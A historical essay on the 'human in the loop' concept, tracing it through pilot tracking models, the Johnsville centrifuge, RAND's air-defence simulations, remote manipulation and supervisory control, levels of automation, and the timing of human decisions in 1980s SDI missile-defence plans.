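Aircraft researchers had recognised this difficulty before the war. McRuer and Krendel quote W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, who doubted that a general analysis was possible because a pilot who follows one law with one aircraft may well follow another with the next. The crossover model avoids this problem by describing the result of the pilot's adaptation. If a designer knows Yc, the model gives the Yp that a trained operator is likely to adopt. *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham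 and colleagues, 1965) reported experiments that varied both the machine and the target's movement, and still described the pilot as "enormously adaptive".

Sperry had put operators in a feedback loop as substitutes for motors. McRuer and Krendel also studied a person in a feedback loop, but they valued the pilot's ability to adapt to the rest of the circuit, which an ordinary motor lacked.

Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, questioned whether all of this adaptation was real. If a linear formula is fitted to a switch whose output is always the same size, the switch's gain appears to fall as its input grows, although the switch itself has not changed. Some of the apparent adaptation in human operators could be an artefact of the same kind. This is a fair objection to reading much into a change in gain. It is less convincing for the differences in the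 table, because a simple switch would not start responding to the rate of change of an error when connected to a different machine.

### What the model leaves out

The most obvious omission is the remnant, which McRuer and Krendel traced to three possible sources in 1957. They described it statistically because no formula could predict it moment by moment. They also warned that their description became increasingly questionable as tasks grew more demanding.

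Gaines reviewed experiments in which Hall asked skilled pilots to control simulated aircraft with different handling. Hall counted the pilots as behaving linearly if the remnant was less than 5 per cent of their output. They met this standard when the aircraft responded quickly and its oscillations died away, and they also tended to rate such aircraft as good to fly. When the aircraft was sluggish and prone to oscillate, the pilots sometimes flicked the stick back and forth between its extremes. A linear model is therefore least reliable for machines that are hard to control, where a designer might most want to know what the pilot will do.

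The model also leaves out learning. An operator's crossover frequency rises with practice until it settles, and the formula describes only the settled state, so it cannot predict how a beginner will progress.

The formula also does not explain how the person chose what to aim for. Elkind told his subjects to keep the circle as close as possible to the dot. This instruction seemed clear for slow targets, but for some of the fastest movements on the pursuit display, subjects could reasonably follow it in two ways. They could try to reproduce every movement of the target, or follow only its slow drift in the hope of a smaller overall error. Elkind recorded some subjects using both tactics. The same person then had two different transfer functions on the same apparatus, because of a decision the person had made outside the loop.

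### "Man in the loop" in print

During these experiments, engineers and psychologists were looking for a term for a person who was part of a circuit, and "biomechanical link" was one of the candidates. Craik's second paper, printed in 1948, was titled "Man as an element in a control system". In August 1949, Fitts organised his discussion of controls around "the concept of man as a link in a control system".

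The title of Beals (1952), *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems*, mentions both the person and the loop. Beals worked in the human engineering division of a US Navy research centre, and the article appeared in the April issue of the journal *Electrical Engineering*. Two years later, H. P. Birmingham and F. V. Taylor titled their paper "A design philosophy for man-machine control systems", without the word "loop".

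None of these titles contains the phrase "man in the loop", but by 1974 McRuer and Krendel wrote of "pilot-in-the-loop systems analysis" as an established activity. There may well be earlier examples. Most of the American research appeared in government reports and university theses, and Fitts's report went to a limited number of engineers and contractors.

The meaning of "in the loop" is easier to establish than its date. In a tracking experiment, the operator was in the loop because the signal had to pass through the operator to get from the display to the machine. If the operator let go of the stick, the loop was open, and the screen still showed the error but nothing acted to reduce it. An unstable machine, such as some aircraft, would also drift further and further off course. Like the crank-turners on a gun director, the operators had to keep correcting for as long as the task lasted,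 and they had nothing to approve.

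## Pilots and air-defence crews in simulators

The tracking experiments often used simulated machines, but their purpose was to find a formula for the person's behaviour. Engineers designing a new aircraft could write equations for the aircraft, but they wanted to know how a pilot would handle it before anyone flew it. So they built man-in-the-loop simulations, in which real pilots controlled simulated aircraft.

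*Studies of Pilot Control During Launching and Reentry of Space Vehicles* (Clark and Woodling, 1959) distinguishes simulators by whether they move. In a fixed-base simulator, the pilot responds to an instrument display. A moving-base simulator adds physical motion to make the flight more realistic. The US Navy's human centrifuge at Johnsville, Pennsylvania, was an unusually powerful moving base.

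### The Johnsville centrifuge

A human centrifuge spins a person at the end of a long arm, pressing them into the seat much as a tight turn or pulling out of a dive does. Pilots measure this force in G, and at 5 G they feel five times their normal weight. According to Crosbie, in *The History of the Dynamic Flight Simulator*, the centrifuges in use by 1945 had arms of 10 to 23 feet and built up force too slowly to match combat flying. The Johnsville centrifuge, which started running in 1950, had a 50-foot arm and could reach 40 G. From 1952 its riders sat in an enclosed gondola inside two gimbals (pivoted rings that motors can turn).

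The gimbals were necessary because the rider feels several forces at once. The spin pushes the rider outwards, gravity pulls down, and any change in the arm's speed pushes the rider forwards or backwards. Ragland, Chambers and colleagues (1964), in *Simulation and Effects of Severe Turbulence on Jet Airline Pilots*, give the formula for the total:

G = (R/g) × √(ω⁴ + α² + (g/R)²)

R is the length of the arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω is the arm's turning speed in radians per second, and α is how quickly that speed is changing. To hold a pilot at a steady 5 G, the arm has to turn at about 1.8 radians per second, or once every three and a half seconds. The outer gimbal also has to tilt the gondola by about 78 degrees so that the combined force runs down the pilot's spine.

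In the early years, the operators controlled each ride with three cams, large hardboard discs that they designed and cut in-house. The cams set the speed of the arm and the direction in which the rider faced the force. The operators could prolong the peak of a ride, but they fixed everything else before the arm began to turn, and the rider could not change it with a stick.

### From passenger to pilot

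In the spring of 1957, the centrifuge staff used this method for the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that would climb out of most of the atmosphere and fall back in. They wanted to know whether a test pilot could withstand re-entry if the pitch damper, a device that reduces the up-and-down swings of the nose, had failed. The pilot could, though the forces were close to the limit. But he rode as a passenger, so nobody learned whether he could have flown the aircraft under those forces.

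The cams for this ride were so complex that the staff needed an analogue computer to work them out. Crosbie recalls that this suggested it would be better to have the computer drive the centrifuge directly during the ride, so that the pilot could be part of the control loop.

The Naval Air Development Center, which ran the centrifuge, described one cycle of this loop. When the pilot pulls back on the stick, the movement goes to the computer, which solves the aircraft's equations of flight to work out how it would respond. The computer moves the instruments to match, so the pilot sees the nose rise. It also calculates the acceleration the pilot would feel and converts this into commands for the arm and the gimbals, so the pilot feels heavier. If the nose has come up too far, the pilot eases the stick forward, and this movement also goes to the computer.

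Like any fixed-base simulator, the centrifuge showed pilots the effects of their actions through the instruments. It also added a second return path, through the pilot's body. A cam-driven ride lacked this second path, so a pilot who pulled the stick would have felt the same forces as one who pushed it.

A simulator's computer had to keep up with the pilot, and the digital computers of the time were too slow. Analogue computers were fast enough because they represent each quantity as a voltage, and all the voltages change together. *Black Magic and Gremlins* (Waltman, 2000), a history of the simulators at NASA's Flight Research Center in California, dates the analogue computers there from 1955. The centre did not add a small digital computer to its X-15 simulator until 1964.

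The first large test of the closed loop at Johnsville came in December 1957, when pilots including Chuck Yeager and Neil Armstrong made 153 simulated X-15 flights on the centrifuge. They felt the accelerations they would have felt in the air, including those caused by their own stick movements. The spring runs had tested whether a body could endure a given force, while the December runs tested the pilot, controls and instruments together. Crosbie reports that the December runs led to the redesign of a major part of the X-15's control system. He does not say how much the same pilots might have discovered in a stationary cockpit, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of putting a pilot in the loop than for the value of using a centrifuge.

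The motion could also mislead pilots. To point the force in the right direction, the gimbals had to rotate the pilot in ways unrelated to how the simulated aircraft was turning. Pilots responded to these rotations, often causing a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the oscillation going. In 1974 the centrifuge staff put four experienced riders in a dark gondola for 212 runs and asked them to point the stick towards whatever felt vertical. The answers were similar enough for the staff to write transfer functions for the riders' sense of direction, to help find centrifuge commands that would feel less wrong.

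The centrifuge is best known for training the early astronauts, who made 1,165 runs on it between 1959 and 1964. They had tasks to perform during these runs, but Crosbie says that, unlike the second set of X-15 runs, these were not closed-loop, because the astronauts did not control the centrifuge or the forces it produced. There may have been exceptions, since he mentions some "pilot controlled" re-entries in a Gemini programme at the end of 1964.

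### An airliner in severe turbulence

A 1964 study shows what experimenters can and cannot learn when only part of the loop is closed. On 12 July 1963, a United Airlines Boeing 720-B flying at 37,500 feet over O'Neill, Nebraska, entered the top of a thunderstorm. The crew lost control, and the aircraft dived to about 12,000 feet before they recovered. Other jets had crashed in similar conditions. The Federal Aviation Agency asked the Johnsville laboratory whether it could reproduce the encounter from the flight recorder data, and whether the motion had affected the pilots in a way that would explain the dive.

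The recorder had logged vertical acceleration, which Ragland and colleagues split into slow swings lasting five to ten seconds and jolts that came one to four times a second. The arm could follow the slow swings, but its motors were too weak for the jolts. The laboratory therefore moved the pilot's seat four feet from the centre of the gondola and jerked the inner gimbal back and forth by up to five degrees, which bounced the pilot up and down. Some of the swings also went below 1 G, which a centrifuge cannot reproduce by spinning, because the pilot already feels 1 G when the arm is at rest and any movement adds to it. For these moments the gimbal tipped the pilot over. One pilot felt the negative force but did not realise that he was upside down.

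Ten pilots took part, eight from airlines and two test pilots from the agency. The airline pilots included the two who had been flying the actual aircraft. Each pilot held a DC-8 control column and tried to keep an artificial horizon level while a mixture of three regular swings pushed it off centre. They did this for six minutes with the centrifuge stationary and six minutes with it reproducing the turbulence, then repeated both runs. The two pilots from the flight called the reproduction excellent.

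The computer ran the pilot's control movements through the equations for a Boeing 720-B and moved the horizon in response, which closed the loop through the pilot's eyes. The loop through the body was open because the laboratory had programmed the turbulence in advance, and a pilot could affect it only by asking to stop.

The turbulence made no statistically significant difference to the pilots' average error scores. In pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, the score was 21.52 with the centrifuge stationary and 21.49 with it moving. In roll it was 29.30 and 30.54. The pilots were sure that the moving runs had been harder, so the experimenters also counted how often the pilots reversed the direction of the control column around the four most violent periods. They counted 95 reversals with the centrifuge stationary and 323 with it moving on the first pair of runs, and 91 and 336 on the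 second.

Ragland and colleagues concluded that the error score was the wrong measure. That may be right, but a reversal was not necessarily a mistake. When the experimenters published their report, they were still analysing the size of the control movements and could not tell which reversals would have caused problems in a real aircraft. The reversal counts could also mean that the pilots worked much harder and did about as well.

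All of the pilots reported a tendency to move the column the wrong way when the force turned negative. The experimenters suspected that when a strong downward force suddenly eases, an illusion makes the pilot misjudge the aircraft's motion and pull when he should push. They proposed that a pilot in a real storm might correct in the wrong direction, overshoot, correct again, and make each swing larger until the aircraft stalled and dived.

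The experiment could not test this claim about a closed loop, because a wrong movement in the centrifuge had no effect on the next force the pilot felt. The experimenters acknowledged that closed-loop runs would have helped, and expected to run a follow-up study in which the pilot would have to fly the simulated aircraft through the turbulence. They also had two pilots fly by feel alone, with no working instruments. Both made some large reversals at what would have been critical moments, but these may have been correct responses to the rotation of the gimbal.

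The operator's background also mattered. Five laboratory volunteers who were not pilots did the same task and seemed to treat it purely as keeping a line level. The airline pilots responded to what the forces would have meant in a real aircraft, and some blamed their involuntary movements on habits from their airline training. A formula fitted to the volunteers would probably not have described the pilots' behaviour.

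### RAND's air-defence crews

At about the same time, psychologists were putting whole organisations into simulators. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, set up a Systems Research Laboratory in Santa Monica, California, in 1951. *The Systems Research Laboratory and Its Program* (Chapman, 1952) described the laboratory's subject as man-machine systems, with an emphasis on the men and how they were organised.

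According to *The Story of SDD*, an internal history (Marzocco, 1956), the laboratory built a fairly complete replica of the air-defence direction centre at Tacoma, Washington, and partial replicas of three early-warning stations that reported to it. The crew of such a centre watched radar screens, took reports by telephone, worked out which aircraft might be hostile and sent fighters to meet them. In the replica, the screens were mock-ups and the aircraft were lists of positions that IBM machines had calculated and printed.

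RAND ran four experiments there:

| Experiment | Crew | When |
|---|---|---|
| Casey | 28 college students | February to June 1952 |
| Cowboy | Military | January and February 1953, for about five weeks |
| Cobra | Military | February 1954, for five weeks |
| Cogwheel | Officers of an air division | June 1954, for two weeks |

Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, gives rounder figures of about forty men and six weeks for each experiment. Marzocco's dates suggest that six weeks was at best typical, since Casey lasted four months and Cogwheel two weeks.

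The students learned so quickly that they could defend their area effectively while doing homework and playing word games. From Cowboy onwards, the experimenters therefore kept making the task harder by changing the number and kind of hostile aircraft and the friendly traffic around them. Chapman reports that the crews increased the load they could handle several times over, and Marzocco reports that the Cowboy crew learned to handle problems that would have been impossible for an untrained crew.

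According to Chapman, the crews managed this by learning to tell important information from unimportant information and finding short cuts in how they processed it, rather than by doing the same work faster. The same people with the same equipment could work quite differently from one day to the next. Like the flying instructor who changed his responses to suit each machine, the crews adapted to the load, but they did so by changing how they divided up and handled the work.

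Chapman attributed the improvement to feedback. If the men wanted the centre to succeed and knew how well it had done, the gap between actual and desired performance would act as an error signal and prompt them to change their methods. This is a closed loop in the engineering sense, although a slow one. It corrected the crew's procedures, unlike a gun crew's loop, which corrected aim.

The faster loop was largely open. Chapman explains that RAND could calculate the aircraft's tracks in advance because the crew's actions hardly affected them. When a fighter reached a bomber, the staff worked out the result by hand. Chapman recognised that systems whose actions strongly change the situation they face would need a simulation that responded as it ran. Much like the airline pilots in the centrifuge, the RAND crews made real decisions about events that were mostly set in advance.

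The experimenters were also part of the loop they were studying. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper about the experiments, describes psychologists who struggled to keep their distance from their subjects because the simulation needed their constant intervention. The experimenters also reported the results to the crew.

The crews improved, but the reason is less certain. Chapman credited realistic practice together with knowledge of results, but because the crews received both, their improvement alone cannot show how much each contributed. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, which Chapman and three colleagues published in 1959, went further and argued that complex systems can perform as desired only if designers and managers leave them flexible enough for people to adapt. The experiments show that flexibility can help a great deal, but they hardly show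 that it is necessary.

The experiments convinced the Air Force to turn them into a training programme. RAND began installing it at radar stations in southern California in August 1954, and by May 1956 it was running in seven air divisions. Crews now trained on their station's own radar screens with simulated aircraft. A machine read spots on 70-millimetre film and displayed them as blips, and operators could switch quickly between the film and live radar.

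### Hardware in the loop, and live, virtual and constructive simulation

Once engineers could replace any part of a system with a simulation, they needed terms for which parts they had replaced. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a real controller runs a simulated machine. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (2019) describes how Mitsubishi connected real motor controllers to a simulated motor. The controller sends its commands and receives the readings a real motor would have produced. In software-in-the-loop testing, the controller is simulated as well, so engineers can begin testing before any of the equipment exists.

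Engineers often choose hardware in the loop to save money. *A Framework for Real Time Hardware in the loop Simulation* (2014) points out that the machine being controlled often costs more than a good simulator. The same paper uses "man-in-the-loop testing" for trials that collect data on how people use a component. In both phrases, the words before "in the loop" name something real that the testers have connected to a simulation.

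A simulation also has to run in real time when the loop includes real hardware. *Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles* (2019) notes that a software-in-the-loop test can run much faster than real time, because the controller and the vehicle are programs on the same computer. A person in the loop imposes the same limit as hardware, which is why Johnsville needed an analogue computer in 1957.

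Military trainers use a different set of words, which depend on whether the people and the equipment are real. The 2011 modelling glossary of the US Defense Department, or DoD, treats live, virtual and constructive simulation as three modes that a single exercise can combine:

| | Real equipment | Simulated equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | Live | Virtual |
| Simulated people | No standard name | Constructive |

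A field exercise with real tanks is a live simulation, since the soldiers and tanks are real but the enemy is not. A pilot in a flight simulator is in a virtual one. In a constructive simulation, a user may order a computed unit to attack, but the program determines what happens. Under the department's definition, a "human-in-the-loop" has a central role in virtual simulation, and the skills listed range from flying an aircraft to deciding whether to commit weapons. The boundaries are not sharp. RAND's training programme, in which real crews watched imaginary aircraft on real radar screens, could reasonably count as live or virtual.

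None of these terms indicates who has authority or who would be responsible for a mistake. The X-15 pilots were in the loop but had nothing to authorise. RAND's crews decided where to send fighters, but they would have been just as much in the loop if they had only plotted tracks. A simulated test of a fully automatic gun, which needs nobody's approval to fire, would also be a man-in-the-loop simulation if a real pilot flew the simulated target aircraft.

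## Remote manipulators and supervisory control

Pilots in a simulator saw the effect of moving the stick almost at once, but someone steering an uncrewed submersible without a cable has to wait. Commands travel as sound, which takes about 2 seconds to reach a vehicle 3 kilometres away, and the first sign of a response takes another 2 seconds to come back. By the crossover model, a 4-second delay makes the loop unstable at any crossover frequency above about 0.4 radians per second, so a person who steers continuously can correct only very slow drifts.

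Engineers who planned to use mechanical arms in space faced the same problem. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) put the signal's round trip to the moon through a relay satellite at five to six seconds. William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, found that remote manipulation was possible despite such delays, contrary to what some people had assumed.

### Move and wait

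Ferrell worked with Thomas Sheridan, also at MIT. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how long people took to pick up a small block with a remote hand at transmission delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. The hand could move in two directions and grasp.

The subjects settled on a strategy that became known as "move and wait". They made a movement, then waited to see where the hand had ended up before making the next one. Each movement was open-loop, but the feedback they got during the pauses closed a slower loop around the whole sequence. A bather could do the same by turning the tap once and leaving it alone until the new water arrived. The water would never swing between hot and cold, but reaching the right temperature would take longer.

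How much longer is easy to estimate:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + N × (delay + reaction time)

N is the number of corrective movements the task requires, and the reaction time is about 0.2 seconds. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without a delay and N is 5. A 4-second delay then adds 5 × (4 + 0.2) = 21 seconds, for a total of 31. Ferrell's subjects followed the strategy so consistently that he could predict their times by counting the movements they made without a delay. People adopt it at delays as short as about a quarter of a second, and it mostly makes them slower rather than less accurate.

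Black tested whether this would also work with an arm that could move and turn in every direction, as a human arm does. He delayed the subjects' view of the arm by 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders at 7.5 inches per second. The first recorded the picture, and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Their times again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay did the most harm to the final positioning, which required the most precision.

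These results probably make the strategy look better than it is. In his preliminary trials, Black had found that long, complicated tasks with a delay tired the subjects, so he chose simple ones for the main experiment. Nothing in his tasks moved by itself, either. If a grasped object starts to slip during a wait, the operator learns about it too late to tighten the grip.

### From operator to supervisor

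One remedy was to put a computer at the remote site to handle whatever needed a quick response. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) described this as changing the person's job from "operator" to "supervisor".

McCandlish's subjects saw a pair of fingers, a block and a hole on a screen. They could steer the fingers with two knobs or start one of three short programs. One program grasped the block and lifted it, another searched for the hole, and the third lowered the block and let go. Each program responded to simulated touch sensors on the fingers, so it could correct its movements without waiting for a signal from the subject. The computer ignored the knobs while a program was running, but the subject could switch the program off at any time.

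The programs helped modestly when the task was hard to do by hand, mainly by reducing how closely subjects had to watch rather than how long the task took. Subjects also needed more training to use them. Some still wanted to see the fingers while a program ran, just to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended.

Another remedy was to leave the steering to the person but improve the display. William Verplank, also at MIT, simulated a submersible about 5,000 feet away, so that sound took one second each way. The acoustic link could carry only one picture every eight seconds. *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* reports that operators without help had to go extremely slowly, and took about five minutes and 40 pictures to follow half of a test course. Verplank then added a symbol that showed where the vehicle should be by now and moved as soon as the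 operator moved the stick. With this symbol, an operator completed the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures.

The operator now worked in a fast loop with a computer's prediction and used the delayed pictures to check it. But Verplank's simulated sea had no currents, so the prediction never had the errors that real currents would cause. He called the results preliminary.

### A loop within a loop

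Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed this work for the US Navy in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. In supervisory control, the teleoperator also has a computer that can make decisions and control it for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors the teleoperator and from time to time operates it directly or reprograms it.

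A diagram from the project shows two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, sensors send readings to the computer, which drives the motors, and the motors change what the sensors detect next. In the outer loop, the computer shows the results to a person on a display, and the person sends back new instructions.

SUPERMAN, a system that T. L. Brooks was building at MIT, shows how the two loops work together. To teach it to remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then pressed more buttons to make the arm grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back, let go and turned again. Otherwise, the arm stopped and returned control to the operator.

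The measured force determined the arm's next action, so this was a closed loop with no human in it. The operator chose the task, set the force, watched the arm and could take over by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. A 4-second acoustic delay would not affect the loop that controlled whether the arm turned the nut again, but it would slow the operator's response to a mistake, because the operator would see the mistake 2 seconds late and the stop command would take another 2 seconds to arrive.

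Wilson and colleagues call this arrangement a real "human in the loop" system, and they are right that the 1978 diagram contains a return path. They also suggest that it may be one of the earliest diagrams to show a loop, but McCandlish had drawn a man, an on-site computer and a machine in much the same arrangement 11 years earlier.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a list of ten levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan's later textbook, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces the list in a wording that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000. In short, it runs:

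| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes all the decisions and takes all the actions |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
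| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The most important boundary for weapons lies between levels 5 and 6. If the person does nothing, a level 5 system waits and a level 6 system acts. In-the-loop and on-the-loop weapons differ in the same way, so the weapon categories can look like a shorter version of the same list.

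The match is only rough because "in the loop" covers everything up to level 5, including both an officer who picks a target from a full radar picture and one who sees a single recommendation and presses a button. Sheridan and Verplank put these two at different levels because the computer does much more of the choosing in the second case. The second officer never sees the rejected options and so has little basis for disagreeing with the recommendation.

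Level 6 is also stricter than Human Rights Watch's definition of "on the loop", because it requires the computer to give the person some time to object before it acts. Suppose a defensive gun fires as soon as it detects a missile, then notifies the operator, and keeps firing at further missiles until the operator switches it off. Each shot is at level 7, because the operator learns of it only afterwards. The operator can still stop the next shot, so many people would describe this gun as human-on-the-loop.

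The levels at the top of the list differ mainly in what the person finds out about the machine's actions. This difference doesn't affect whether the person can stop an action, and the weapon categories don't account for it. But it matters a great deal to the outer loop, because a supervisor needs to know what the machine did in order to correct its instructions for next time.

A deeper problem is that the level depends on what counts as one action. SUPERMAN's operator approved the removal of a nut by pressing a button to start the program, but did not approve each turn of the wrist and could only interrupt. The operator was therefore "in the loop" for the task and "on the loop" for each movement. Air Marshal Hill's advance permission to fire at V-1s in the gun belt raises the same question. Anyone who wants to keep a human in the loop of a weapon has to specify whether the human approves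 a shot, a target, or an hour of firing within some area.

A single level cannot describe a whole system either. Gawron reports that the 2000 paper divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers could automate each separately. A weapon could require human approval before firing, at level 5, while its software automatically selected which radar echoes to display.

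The same supervisor can be described as either in the loop or on the loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes Sheridan's later definition of supervisory control, in which a person intermittently programs "a computer that itself closes an autonomous control loop". It calls this supervisor a human in the loop, and gives the example of an operator who overrides an armed drone when it mistakes a civilian for a combatant. Under the weapon categories, an operator whose role is to override is on the loop. Both usages make sense, depending on which loop the speaker means, because the supervisor is outside the inner loop that the computer closes but inside the outer one.

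### Out of the loop with full authority

Supervisory control relies on the person being able to take over when the computer fails. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", the difficulty that operators of automated systems have in resuming manual control after a failure. A 1972 patent for automated aircraft control had already used the phrase.

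Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a specialised field. They compared five conditions, which Gawron describes and which correspond fairly well to the levels and the weapon categories:

| Condition | Who does what | Nearest level | Nearest weapon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person decides and acts | 1 | None, as nothing is automated |
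| Decision support | The system suggests, and the person decides and acts | 4 | In the loop |
| Consensual AI | The system decides and acts if the person agrees | 5 | In the loop |
| Monitored AI | The system decides and acts unless the person vetoes | 6 | On the loop |
| Full automation | The system decides and acts, and the person does nothing | 10 | Out of the loop |

The expert system then failed, and the subjects had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had been out of the loop took longer to decide, and these delays were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on and what it implied. Gawron also reports that, across the five conditions, the percentage of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation.

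This may happen because people who rely on automation lose their skills, stop paying attention, or receive different feedback from the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people take in less when they watch decisions being made than when they make them themselves. That is plausible, especially since subjects are unlikely to lose a skill during one experiment. But some subjects may have trusted the system and stopped checking, which is harder to rule out than skill loss.

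Studies of professional pilots suggest that both attention and skill matter over longer periods. Gawron describes a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots reported that their thoughts had wandered from the task 21 per cent of the time when the flight went as planned, and 7 per cent when it did not. The study did not isolate the effect of automation. In another study, 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator had kept their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand, but were worse at navigating and recognising failures without the automation. A third study, of 110 professional pilots, found weaker manual skills among those who used automation. The evidence on hand-flying is therefore mixed, but a supervisor mostly needs to keep track of the situation and notice failures, and those abilities had declined in the 747 pilots.

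Once the expert system failed in the 1995 experiment, every subject had complete control, without having to ask permission or act before a countdown ended. The subjects who had only been watching were "out of the loop" because they did not know enough about the situation to use that control well. For weapons, the phrase means instead that nobody can intervene.

The same could happen to the operator of a human-on-the-loop weapon. Suppose the operator has watched the weapon engage 50 targets correctly and then has ten seconds to veto the 51st, which is an airliner. The operator still has the authority to veto and a working button, but if they have stopped following the tracks, they may need most of the ten seconds to work out what the weapon is aiming at. An observer without a veto button has no control, however closely they follow the tracks.

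Wilson and colleagues conclude that Endsley and Kiris were mainly describing an information loop rather than a control loop. This is right about the symptom, a lack of awareness, but less convincing about the cause. Endsley and Kiris found that the amount of control people had was a major factor in how much awareness they lost, so taking away someone's decisions can leave them less informed even if the display stays the same. Giving a passive supervisor some of the decisions may therefore help more than adding screens.

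Designers have tried to apply this idea by choosing intermediate levels of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that varied how a person and a computer divided the work in a simulated control task, with the aim of keeping the operator involved. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such data can guide design decisions in complex workplaces, and question whether the levels predict much. Sheridan notes in his textbook that he and Verplank never intended their list as design guidance. The 1995 result is a good reason to doubt that a veto alone keeps a person in effective control, but it does not show which level of automation would do so in a weapon.

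## The 1987 United States law on human decisions in missile defence

The subjects in Endsley and Kiris's experiment were slow to take over from a failed computer, but they had the chance to do so. In the 1980s, American officials were planning a defence against nuclear missiles that might have to fire before anyone could decide whether it should.

President Ronald Reagan called for this defence in a television speech in March 1983. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Many of its designs relied on satellites that would destroy missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the rocket engines are burning.

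Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explained the appeal of attacking missiles in their boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A missile in this phase gives off so much heat that satellites can detect it from far away, and it is easier to damage than the warheads it carries. After burnout, a large missile can release ten warheads and many decoys, all of which the defence has to deal with. Stopping the engines even moments before burnout makes the warheads fall far short of their targets.

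But the boost phase is short, and it comes at the start of an attack, when commanders know least about it. The Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes and the American MX for about three. Studies for the Defense Department found that a missile the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried a quarter less payload.

### How much time a person would have

One of Carter's examples was a satellite that carried small interceptor rockets. If an interceptor flies at 5 kilometres per second and has 300 seconds to reach an SS-18, it can travel 1,500 kilometres. With that range, the United States would need about 240 satellites to keep the Soviet Union covered at all times. This calculation uses all 300 seconds for the interceptor's flight, leaving no time to notice the launch, confirm that it is an attack or decide to fire.

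The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) supplies one of the missing figures. It estimated that computers might take 5 to 10 seconds to get from an observation to an order to fire. Neither study put a figure on human confirmation or decision, so people would get whatever was left:

time for people = powered flight − computer processing − interceptor's flight

Allowing 10 seconds for processing and using Carter's interceptor, the budget looks like this:

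| Missile | Powered flight | Left if the interceptor flies 500 km (100 s) | Left if it flies 1,000 km (200 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 300 s | 190 s | 90 s |
| MX type | 180 s | 70 s | None (30 s too late) |
| Fast-burning type | 50 s | None (60 s too late) | None (160 s too late) |

Even a 90-second window would leave less than 90 seconds for thought, because in that time somebody would have to judge whether the launch was an attack, reach a person with the authority to respond, get a decision and send the order to the satellites. Any delay before a satellite first saw the missile would also use up part of the 90 seconds.

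More satellites would allow more time before firing, because each interceptor would have a shorter distance to fly. Carter estimated that interceptors with a range of 1,000 kilometres would require 400 satellites. So if steps taken on the ground delayed firing by 100 of the SS-18's 300 seconds, the defence would need about 160 more satellites than if it fired instantly. Faster interceptors would also help, but doubling their speed would raise the weight of an idealised rocket from 80 to 420 kilograms.

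Neither remedy would have helped much against the fast-burning missile. An interceptor 400 kilometres up would have to descend about 300 kilometres to reach it, which takes 60 seconds at 5 kilometres per second. The missile burns out in 50 seconds, so the interceptor would arrive too late even if a computer fired it the moment the missile launched.

Lasers would nearly eliminate flight time, since light covers 2,000 kilometres in less than a hundredth of a second. But a laser has to stay on each missile long enough to damage it. If that took five seconds, a figure Carter used for illustration, each laser could hit 12 missiles a minute, so a minute's deliberation during a mass attack could let 12 more through.

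### "Positive man-in-the-loop" control

Critics soon asked who would make the decision. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the Star Wars films, for president because he would at least be on line all the time.

The Office of Technology Assessment expected few opportunities for people to intervene once a battle had begun. It listed four that designers were considering: putting the system on alert, releasing the weapons, switching the computers to a back-up method of calculation, and choosing from a set of prepared tactics for the last phase of the battle. Computers would do the tracking, aiming and firing.

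The same study described a hypothetical battle in which the system would authorise firing on orders from a higher authority if it could get them, and "as pre-authorized if not". In the example, if three or more missiles went up within a minute, computers in space would launch interceptors when they detected the fourth, with no human approval needed after the first launch.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the part of the Defense Department that ran the programme, described its plans in more reassuring terms. In its *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture*, sent to the appropriations committees in January 1988, it promised that the defence would be under "positive man-in-the-loop command and control" from centres in the United States.

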